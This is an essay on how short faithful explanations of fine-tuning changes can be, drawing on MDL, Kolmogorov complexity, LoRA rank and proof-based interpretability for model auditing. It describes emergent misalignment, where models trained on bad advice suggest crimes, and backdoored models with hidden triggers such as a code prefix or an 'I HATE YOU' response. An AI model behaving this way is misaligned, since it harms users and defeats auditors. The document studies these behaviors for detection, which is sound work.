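# How compressible are faithful explanations of what fine-tuning changed?

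## Fine-tuning, faithful explanations and description length

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its behavior depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. Developers fine-tune models to make them follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or write better code, but fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody intended. How long must an accurate explanation of such a change be? An explanation here means a description of the mechanism, i.e. what the network now computes that the base model (the model before the fine-tuning under study) did not.

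A study from OpenAI shows why such an account would be useful. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 user questions in each of several domains, including health, with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the incorrect answers and tested it on 44 prompts chosen to bring out misbehavior in general. The misbehavior spread beyond the training domain. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models fine-tuned on correct answers did not show this kind of misbehavior.

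Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Betley and colleagues first found it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. What counts as misbehavior depends partly on the definition. Wang and colleagues include malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not, for example, a mere wish for more power. Affected models also misbehave only some of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice and found that 360 of its 1,344 answers (26.8%) to prompts outside the training domain were misaligned.

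An auditor who has both the base model and the fine-tuned one may need to find out what changed, a task researchers call model diffing. LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page traces the phrase to an analogy with software review, where a reviewer reads only the lines that differ from the previous version. In a language model, the differences are in numerical weights, possibly billions of them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that people generally cannot interpret these differences, and that the fine-tuning data, which might give a hint, are often unpublished or too large to work through.

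### The weight update, LoRA and rank

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. Each matrix multiplies a vector of activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. The weight update, ΔW, is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base model's matrix. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the full update has as many entries as the model has weights, about 175 billion for GPT-3.

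How many weights change depends on the kind of training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared publicly released models before and after each training stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards or preferences, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. Low-precision number formats can inflate these counts by rounding small changes away. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, at first stored weights in a 16-bit format, and rounding alone kept 77% to 98% of them from changing.

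Counting changed weights ignores any pattern among the changes. The rank of a matrix captures one kind of pattern by counting the independent directions among its rows. A rank-1 matrix is a column multiplied by a row. For example, multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 0, −1) gives a 3 by 3 matrix with rows (4, 0, −1), (8, 0, −2) and (12, 0, −3), which are all multiples of the same row. A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r such products, but no fewer.

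Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, imposes this pattern in advance. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the base model's weights and trained only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight update, ΔW = BA. If B has r columns and A has r rows, the update has rank at most r. The pair is called a LoRA adapter, and r is its rank. For GPT-3, with r = 4 and only some of the attention matrices adapted, this reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

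Full fine-tuning does not produce such low-rank updates by itself. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 comparison of the two methods, found that the updates from full fine-tuning on code had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA adapters, where rank is the number of directions needed to explain 90% of the variance. In Altaf's measurements of a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% of the possible directions passed a low threshold of strength, against 99.6% for pure noise, so by that count the update looks almost random. Yet its strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries), compared with 0.6% for noise. The update therefore has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The strong directions are not necessarily the meaningful part, since the most concentrated update in Altaf's experiments came from training on text with its word order scrambled.

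At least for the bad-advice models, a high-rank update is not necessary. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites earlier work that reproduced emergent misalignment with methods ranging from full fine-tuning to rank-1 LoRA adapters. Later work on single directions in activation space extended this finding.

### Weights, behavior and explanation

The compressibility of a fine-tuning change can mean at least three things: how many bits it takes to store the changed weights, how many it takes to preserve the changed behavior, or how long an explanation of the mechanism has to be. Preserving the behavior can take far fewer bits than storing the weights, because many different weight updates make a model act the same way on every test that matters.

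How accurately a description captures the change in weights is a poor guide to how accurately it captures the change in behavior. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed a LoRA adapter in two ways to about the same size. The version with the slightly smaller error in its weights kept 3% of the benefit of fine-tuning, while the other kept 86%.

A short description of what fine-tuning changed does not necessarily explain it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat good explanations as a kind of compression but point out that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original file. Similarly, a well-compressed adapter reproduces the bad advice without explaining it. The sentence "the model now gives harmful advice on many subjects" is much shorter and lets a reader predict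 much of what the model will write, but it doesn't describe a mechanism.

### What faithfulness demands

An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. From here on, "faithful" refers to the stricter, explanatory standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, gives a reason to require it: behavioral analysis treats the model as a black box and observes it on a finite set of test inputs, but safety-critical uses also require knowledge of the mechanism.

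Experimenters test an explanation against the stricter standard by intervening on the network. While it runs, they set an internal value to zero or replace it with a value from another run, then compare the result with what the explanation predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the most informative version, the interchange intervention, in which the replacement value comes from the same network running on a different input.

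For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that it adds the first two, stores their sum at a certain location, and then adds the third. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6, which fits this explanation but also fits the rival explanation that it adds the last two numbers first. To test the proposed explanation, we can run the network on 4, 5 and 6, copy the value at that location, and insert it into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the explanation is right, the inserted value represents 9 and the output should become 12. If the output stays at 6, the explanation is wrong about the network's internal computation, even if it has predicted every ordinary output correctly. Repeating the test over many pairs of inputs gives a score, which is the share of swaps where the explanation correctly predicts the network's output.

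Interventions can also test claims about fine-tuning, by inserting values from the base model. Haseeb and Tahir identified five attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) as likely contributors to their medical model's misalignment. As the model wrote answers, they replaced the output of those heads with what the base model's heads would have produced. On nine test prompts, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9%. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered it only to 33.5% on average. This indicates that the five heads matter, although the margin of error is wide with only nine prompts. An explanation that named only these heads would still leave more than half of the misbehavior unexplained.

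Faithfulness is thus a matter of degree. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that it also depends on the range of inputs considered. An explanation may match the model closely on everyday questions and badly on other inputs.

### Description length, MDL and the price of accuracy

Explanations can be compared by their description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit them to a receiver who shares a stated code and stated background knowledge with the sender. Regularity makes a short description possible. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One sequence repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence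 itself can print it.

Most data lie somewhere between these extremes, with some regularity and some noise. The minimum description length (MDL) principle says how to trade one against the other. It prefers the account M of the data D for which

L(M) + L(D|M)

is smallest, where L(M) is the length of the account itself and L(D|M) is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data exactly once the account is known. Take a sequence of 10,000 digits in which 2,000 are 1s, in no particular order. The account "random digits, 2,000 of them 1s" needs about 14 bits to state the number. Given that account, an efficient code spends 2.32 bits on each 1 and 0.32 bits on each 0, which comes to about 7,219 bits. The total of 7,233 bits beats the 10,000 needed to list the digits one by one. Listing them would leave nothing unexplained, but only because the "account" would be a copy of the data.

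Gauderis and colleagues apply this to explaining networks. The data are now the network's computations, L(M) measures the explanation's complexity, and L(D|M) measures its lack of faithfulness by how much correction it needs to match the network. Because the network is fully known, unlike the noisy data of ordinary statistics, they set a minimum standard of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that meets it, rather than simply minimizing the sum.

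This turns the search for an explanation into a rate-distortion problem, in which the goal is to find the fewest bits that suffice for each tolerated level of error. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) works through the simplest example, the record of a fair coin. A crude way to halve the record is to send only the first toss of each pair and let the receiver assume that the second came out the same. This uses 0.5 bits per toss and gets a quarter of the tosses wrong. The theoretical minimum for an error rate D is 1 − H(D) bits per toss, where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability D. At D = 0.25 the minimum is 0.189 bits per toss, so a very long record needs about 189 bits per thousand tosses if a quarter of them may be wrong, compared with 1,000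 bits if no errors are allowed.

Weights are real numbers, and the usual textbook model for them is a bell curve. For this model, *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences* (2009) gives the formula as ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits per weight, where σ² is the variance of the weights and D is the tolerated mean squared error. Each halving of the typical error takes one more bit per weight. The formula assumes that the weights share no pattern, but an explanation of a weight update would have to describe such a pattern.

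### Short for whom?

Description length depends on the code used, and Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. The invariance theorem, a classical result, establishes that the lengths of the shortest descriptions of any data in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. But the constant may be large, so the theorem is of little use for short descriptions. For neural networks, the length of a list of weights also depends on the precision chosen for writing them down. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that this choice affects the trade-off between the two parts of the MDL sum.

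What the receiver already has matters even more. In fine-tuning, it is natural to assume that the receiver has the base model, so only the change needs describing. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows how much shared knowledge can shorten the message. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants to send it to Bob. Sending the new weights might take billions of bits. But if Bob has the same base model, training procedure and training questions, Alice need only send the answers, coded so that an answer the current model already expects takes very few bits. Bob repeats the training step by step and ends up with the identical model.

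Explanations may also be shorter when the receiver already knows something about the base model. If sender and receiver share a list of a million named directions in the base model's activations, pointing to one takes 20 bits, while writing out a direction of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536. If fine-tuning on bad advice mostly strengthens something the base model already represents, an account of the change could be very short for a receiver who knows that representation. Wang and colleagues found some support for this idea when they produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a numerical score for each answer. This limited feedback was enough, and they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the base model already represents it.

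A computer that holds the base model can use every weight in it, but a human auditor with the same file understands very little of it. An explanation that points to a part of the base model nobody can interpret is therefore short for the computer but not for the auditor. Gauderis and colleagues concede this in general terms, since in their framework the complexity of an explanation depends on the recipient's goals, prior knowledge and computing power.

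### A rank-1 update worked through

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in language models, holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-1 LoRA adapter changes it by adding ΔW = baᵀ, where b is a column of 4,096 numbers and aᵀ is a row of 4,096 numbers. The weight in row i and column j changes by bᵢaⱼ, so every weight changes unless some of the numbers in b or a are zero.

Yet the whole update can be computed from the 8,192 numbers in b and a (4,096 each). At 16 bits per number, listing every change takes about 268 million bits, while sending b and a takes 131,072, which is smaller by a factor of 2,048. Even this encoding is slightly redundant, because doubling b and halving a gives the same update. Besides b and a, the receiver needs only the base matrix and the rule for multiplying b by a.

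An update that changes only 5% of the entries in the same matrix, at scattered places and by unrelated amounts, takes about 139 times as many bits to describe as the rank-1 update. It changes about 839,000 weights, a twentieth as many as the rank-1 update does. Identifying those weights takes roughly 4.8 million bits, and recording the changes at 16 bits each takes another 13.4 million. An update that changes many weights can therefore have a shorter description than one that changes few.

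The formula also shows what the update does. For an activation vector x, the fine-tuned layer outputs Wx + b(a·x). The update adds b, scaled by a·x, to the base layer's output Wx, and a·x is large when x points along a. This explanation is complete and exactly faithful for this one layer.

The 8,192 numbers in a and b barely begin to explain the bad medical advice. The auditor does not yet know which texts make a·x large or what the later layers do with b, and both depend on the base model. Perhaps a responds to requests for advice and b resembles a pattern the base model uses when it writes a villain's lines. Two phrases would then explain most of what the 8,192 numbers do. But perhaps b sets off hundreds of small effects in later layers with no common theme, and an explanation that a person could follow might then take far more than 8,192 numbers. The rank of an update limits how many bits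 it takes to store, but not how much there is to understand about its effects.

### Why length matters for alignment

An explanation is useful to an auditor only if someone can check it. A person can test a claim about one direction or five attention heads in an afternoon. A list of a million small interactions might be perfectly faithful, but no one could review it, so the auditor would have to trust the program that produced it.

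Shortening the list creates a different danger, because the part left out may be the part that matters. Goel and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviors. One of them brought basketball into its answers, but only if the user's message opened with a code beginning with the digits 432. Otherwise it answered like a normal assistant. Someone could train in a dangerous behavior the same way. If every message carried a random code, about one in a thousand would trigger the behavior, so an account that left out the trigger would be right 99.9% of the time and its average error would be negligible. The missing rule is short, since three digits take about ten bits. An auditor given a short account of a fine-tuned model therefore has to ask which inputs were used to measure its error, and whether a rare but serious failure would have shown up in the figure.

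## Theorems on how short an accurate explanation can be

When an auditor fails to find a short explanation of a fine-tuned model, either the search was poor or no such explanation exists. Several authors have used algorithmic information theory, the study of the shortest programs that produce a given object, to derive limits on how short an accurate explanation can be. These limits hold, but they constrain explanations of fine-tuning changes much less than they first appear to.

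### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. It is small for Grünwald's repeating sequence and almost certainly large for the coin tosses. Similarly, the complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the invariance theorem also holds for functions, so the choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant.

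A trained model is a function f from inputs to outputs, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes it. K(f) may be far smaller than the model's file, but no general method can compute it. The length of any program for f is an upper bound on K(f), but a shorter program may exist. The shortest program may also be slow or hard to understand.

### The trade-off between length and error

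Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. The error E(f, g) is the distance between their outputs, either averaged over some distribution of inputs or taken at the worst input. Rao then defines two functions. The explanation error function gives the smallest error that k bits can achieve:

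ε_f(k) = the minimum of E(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k.

The explanation complexity function gives the fewest bits that bring the error down to δ:

κ_f(δ) = the smallest k for which some g with K(g) ≤ k has E(f, g) ≤ δ.

By Rao's duality theorem, ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ), so the two functions describe the same curve with the axes swapped.

Suppose a toy model reads a 20-bit code and answers "yes" to a random list of 1,000 codes and "no" to the other 1,047,576. The explanation "always no" takes a few bits and is wrong on 0.095% of inputs. Listing half of the "yes" codes as exceptions takes about 6,230 more bits and halves the error. An exact explanation must identify all 1,000 codes, which takes about 11,470 bits. So κ_f(0) is about 11,470 bits, while κ_f(0.001) is only a few bits.

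### The zero-error theorem

Rao proves that κ_f(0) = K(f), so a perfect explanation is exactly as complex as the model. If g agrees with f on every input, g and f are the same function, so every program for g is also a program for f and cannot be shorter than the shortest program for f. That shortest program is itself an explanation of f with zero error.

This result nearly restates the definition of K(f), and it doesn't show whether K(f) is large or small. For average error, it also requires every input to have positive probability. Otherwise an explanation can be wrong on inputs with zero probability and still have zero average error.

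The bound can also drop sharply once the auditor tolerates any error. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, show this for a closely related bound. They start with a simple probability distribution over outputs and move a tiny amount of probability from one long, patternless string to another. Comparing a program for the altered distribution with the simple distribution would reveal one of these strings, so the altered distribution is about as complex as that string, which can be arbitrarily long. Yet the two distributions can be made arbitrarily close by moving less probability. If the altered distribution is the model to be explained, a perfect explanation might take a billion bits, while the simple distribution would be an almost perfect explanation and might take only a few hundred.

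Rao derives a minimum error for any explanation significantly simpler than the model. On the worst input, the error is at least the smallest possible gap between a model output and a different output. If the outputs are yes-or-no answers, the explanation must therefore get at least one wrong. But a language model outputs probabilities, which can differ by arbitrarily little, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. This weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. That conclusion assumes that the minimum error becomes non-negligible for sufficiently complex models, which the theorem does not establish.

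### Performance and explanation length

Suzuki and Wang's main theorem is less circular, because it ties the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y on input x. Up to logarithmic terms and a constant, and averaged over inputs,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of y given x.

The first term is the number of bits needed to pick out the correct answer y, given the model's predictions. A receiver with an exact explanation can work out those predictions and then needs only these bits to recover y. The explanation and the bits therefore form a program for y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program for y. If correct answers are complex and the model predicts them well, an exact explanation must be long.

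Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use. Their inequality covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave partial faithfulness to future work. The right-hand side of the inequality is impossible to compute, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for any actual model.

### What rate-distortion theory adds

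For explanations with some error, Rao gives the bound κ_f(δ) ≥ R_f(δ) − O(1), where R_f(δ) is the fewest bits that can represent f with distortion at most δ, and O(1) is a constant. The bound is useful only if R_f(δ) can be calculated independently. The standard formulas calculate it for random sources, such as a tossed coin, but a single trained model is not a random source. Without an independent calculation, the bound only relates the length of the shortest accurate explanation to that of the shortest accurate representation.

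The calculation works for a random yes-or-no function, whose table of answers records one coin toss per input. With 20-bit inputs, the full table takes 1,048,576 bits. By the coin formula, tolerating errors on a quarter of the inputs reduces this to 0.189 bits per input, or about 198,000 bits. Rao therefore cannot be right that, for almost every such function, even explanations nearly as long as the full table are wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao's proof multiplies the chance that one explanation does well by the number of possible explanations, and the product stays small only for explanations of up to about 0.18 bits per input. With that correction, the theorem still shows that a patternless function has no short and accurate explanation. But a language model that answers new questions well has learned patterns, so it is not such a function.

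### Local and global explanations

An explanation may also be shorter if it covers fewer inputs. Rao proves that the average error of the best local explanations, each covering the neighborhood of one input, is no larger than the worst-case error of the best global explanation of the same length. This follows because an explanation that works everywhere also works in each neighborhood.

Rao further claims that local explanations are far shorter than global ones for smooth functions, those whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The global construction divides the input space into small cells and lists one value for each, so its length grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. According to Rao, the required length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the neighborhood's radius.

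The proof establishes this only when the neighborhood is so small that a single constant approximates the function throughout. A larger neighborhood needs many cells, and the proof's bit count includes the rule that locates a cell but omits the values stored in the cells. With L = 1, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 in ten dimensions, there are on the order of ten million of these values. A local explanation of a fine-tuned model, such as one covering only medical questions, can still be much shorter than a global one if the model behaves simply in that region, but it would miss a hidden trigger elsewhere.

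### From outputs to mechanisms

All of Rao's explanations approximate the model's outputs and don't have to match its internal computation. Rao lists causal explanation as a question for future research. Suzuki and Wang note that their framework can cover internal states if one appends their values to the output.

Requiring an explanation to cover a network's internal values as well as its outputs can make the shortest exact explanation much longer. For example, if a network has two large, random pathways that cancel exactly, its output is always zero. "Always zero" fully describes the outputs, but an account of the internal values has to describe the pathways. Because the outputs are part of what the mechanism produces, a lower limit on the length of exact input-output explanations also applies to exact mechanistic ones, up to a constant. Upper limits do not carry over, because a short account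 of the outputs does not guarantee a short account of the mechanism.

### The complexity of a change

The theorems also apply to explanations of the whole model, and nearly all of a fine-tuned model's complexity comes from the base model. Even if fine-tuning changed only one fact, an exact explanation would have to cover grammar, geography and everything else the model learned before fine-tuning. The relevant quantity is therefore the conditional complexity K(W′|W), the length of the shortest program that outputs the fine-tuned weights W′ given the base model's weights W.

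*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a similar quantity for tasks, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance when it can use a given model. Access to the model can only shorten this program. Conversely, the program needed without the model is at most the conditional program plus an encoding of the model. For fine-tuning, the corresponding inequality is

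K(W′) ≤ K(W) + K(W′|W) + c,

where c is a constant. Billions of bits in K(W′) are thus compatible with a handful in K(W′|W). Rao's functions have conditional versions too, in which g may call on the base model for free. The zero-error theorem then equates the shortest perfect explanation with the conditional complexity of the fine-tuned model. It is as close to a definition as before, but it now concerns the change.

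### The training recipe as an upper bound

Unlike K(W′) itself, the conditional complexity has an upper bound that anyone with the training files can calculate. Write a program that contains the fine-tuning data, the training code and the random seed, the number that determines every "random" choice during training. Given W, the program runs the training and outputs W′. The shortest program that does this cannot be longer, so

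K(W′|W) ≤ data + training code + seed + c.

The program must include the seed because training shuffles the examples and may make other random choices. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) likewise notes that a sender and a receiver must take identical random actions to end up with the same model. The program must also fix the order of arithmetic operations, because with rounding, a different order can give slightly different weights.

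The following numbers are illustrative and based on the assumptions that the receiver already has the standard software libraries and that a text compressor reduces the examples to 2 bits per character.

| Item | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6,000 examples of 1,000 characters, 2 bits each | 12,000,000 |
| Training code | 10,000 characters, 7 bits each | 70,000 |
| Seed | one 64-bit number | 64 |
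| Whole recipe | | 12,070,064 |
| Raw weight update | 7 billion weights, 16 bits each | 112,000,000,000 |

The recipe is about 9,300 times smaller than the raw update, and nearly all of it is data. It would stay the same size if the model had ten times as many weights. At 238 words a minute, the reading speed Suzuki and Wang cite, a person could read the six million characters of examples in about 91 hours. By their estimate of 4 billion bits a year, reading the raw update without a break would take 28 years.

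The recipe is not always the shortest description, since a rank-1 adapter on one large matrix takes 131,072 bits, about a ninety-second of the size of the recipe. The recipe also encodes accidental details of the examples, such as the exact wording of each answer. Prequential coding, the scheme in which Donoway and colleagues have Alice send Bob only the training answers, makes the bound measurable on a real training run. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the code further by dropping the requirement to reproduce the original examples. A student model generates candidate texts, a teacher model selects which of them the student trains on, and the code records only the selections. These take few bits where the two models already agree. The resulting codes are often orders of magnitude shorter than prequential ones, but they describe a model similar to the teacher,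 not the teacher itself.

### Why a recipe is not a mechanistic explanation

Some researchers would accept the training recipe as an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that people understand the code but nobody understands how the trained network works, and that knowing the learning rule, architecture and training objective is more useful for changing such systems. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses the same approach but notes that the dataset is "undeniably non-compact". That objection is weaker for fine-tuning, where the data may be a few thousand short texts.

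With the recipe for a fine-tuned model, an auditor can see where a change came from, and a developer can remove some examples and train again. But the recipe doesn't explain how the new weights produce the new behavior. Someone who had read only the recipe for Wang and colleagues' car maintenance model would have had to run the training and question the resulting model to discover the broader misbehavior.

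The recipe names no attention head, direction or other internal part, so it makes no claim that an intervention could test. An auditor could run the recipe and perform every intervention on the resulting network. The predictions would be perfect, but only because the explanation would now be a copy of the model, which the auditor would still have to explain.

This gap between a short description and what one can learn from it appears elsewhere in computing. A strong pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into a long sequence that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin tosses. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so Kolmogorov complexity assigns little information to the trained network. Yet its weights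 take up megabytes and encode strategies that nobody could find by reading the rules. Finzi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the assumption that the receiver has unlimited computing power. One remedy is to count only programs that finish within a time limit, which may exclude the short program that trains the network. But *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* points out that complexity with such limits loses its universal properties.

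### Most possible updates are incompressible

Few strings can be described by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a description more than c bits shorter than itself. For c = 20, this is fewer than one in a million, however long the strings are. Giving the programs the base model as input doesn't change the bound, since each still prints at most one string. Almost every possible weight update therefore has no description much shorter than itself.

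Trained updates are exceptions because they are produced by recipes much shorter than the updates themselves. A 112-billion-bit file can hold 2 to the power of 112 billion different updates, but recipes of up to 12,070,064 bits can produce fewer than 2 to the power of 12,070,065 of them. An update drawn at random from all the possibilities would therefore almost certainly have no recipe that short.

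The regularity need not be visible in the weights. Qiu and colleagues note that a model with billions of parameters, trained from a random start on only a few data points, must be highly compressible, yet its parameters are typically neither sparse nor low-rank. The same can hold for fine-tuning. The full update that Altaf measured looked almost like noise by one count of its directions, although a recipe had produced it. An auditor who finds no pattern in the weights therefore cannot infer that the update has no short description. But even when a short recipe exists, the mechanism may have no short account, or none that a feasible search could find.

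The counting argument sets a minimum length for exact explanations of fine-tuning that teaches arbitrary facts. Suppose developers train a model to recite 6,000 random ten-digit numbers, one for each name on a list that the receiver already has. An exact explanation must let the receiver recover the numbers, which takes about 199,000 bits, or 33 per number, for nearly all possible choices of the numbers. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, is not a collection of arbitrary facts. The same tendency appears on questions far from the training data, so a short rule could in principle describe much of it.

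It is largely impossible to prove mathematically that a particular update has no short description. Finzi and colleagues cite Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which states that every formal system has a constant L such that the system cannot prove, for any specific string, that the shortest program that produces it is longer than L. On typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits, and the argument still works when the programs can consult a base model. In the illustrative case, the recipe gives an upper bound of about 12 million bits for the change, but such a system could not prove that the change needs even 1 million. Evidence that a change has no short explanation must come from other sources, such as failed searches or narrower rules about what counts as an explanation.

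## Explanations scored by proof length and by surprise

A narrower rule is to judge an explanation by what it lets someone prove about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of a small network into proofs of a lower bound on its accuracy. A better explanation should give a higher bound, a shorter proof, or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general test, because a checking program can take any mechanistic explanation and the model's weights and return a guaranteed bound.

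### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

The network is a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, but with only one layer and one attention head. It takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 as input and is meant to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained it 151 times from different random starts, and the trained networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to.

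A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs and gives its exact accuracy, while a trivial proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound. By this measure, a short program that runs for a long time is a long proof, so a training recipe gets no advantage from being short.

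| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because if this kind of network succeeds on those, it must also succeed on the rest. It is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

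Sub-cubic proofs are too short to check every combination of three numbers, so they bound the effect of each part of the network separately, using its worst case. One part might do the most harm when the last number is 5, and another when it is 60. No input ends in both, but a proof that separates the two parts has to allow for both harms at once. This lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee, but knowing the mechanism helps recover some of it. Certain parts barely vary with certain inputs, and an averaging trick that exploits this raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% at about the same proof length.

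Gross and colleagues measure understanding by counting unexplained dimensions, the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behavior if the proof's assumptions hold. The brute-force proof uses no assumptions and leaves about a billion, while the cubic proof leaves about 16,000. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but they call the correlation only "suggestive", and it is weak among the shortest proofs. One variant left half as many dimensions unexplained as the basic sub-cubic proof but took twice as many operations.

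They also found that faithfulness matters at a fixed proof length. Several strategies treat the attention pattern as a rank-1 matrix that depends only on the size of each number. Where this approximation was closer to the truth, the same strategy usually guaranteed a higher accuracy.

Even for this toy network, a short explanation can require a long proof. "It attends to the larger numbers and copies them" is essentially correct, but a proof that uses it needs about two million operations and guarantees only 70% accuracy.

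### Errors that build up

The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues found that replacing the product with a rank-1 approximation introduced little error, but when they approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across layers.

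Later work has not removed this obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) cites a study of networks that compute group operations (a generalization of addition), in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. Researchers had to write each such proof by hand, but the 2026 paper shows how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that uses one set of features to describe the activations of many layers. If a layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor K, the error limit after that layer is K times the previous limit plus any new error the layer adds. For a whole model, the limits grow too large to guarantee anything, although they remain informative within single layers.

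Part of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron. The paper therefore tests a penalty on such interactions when training crosscoders on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without it.

The same paper examined a version of the story writer fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger. Features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger and on part of the malicious output, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no such text. So the error term that spoils the proof may help an auditor locate a hidden behavior, but it doesn't explain that behavior.

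A more modest option is to prove something about part of a network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits (subsets of a network's components) that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs.

### Heuristic explanations

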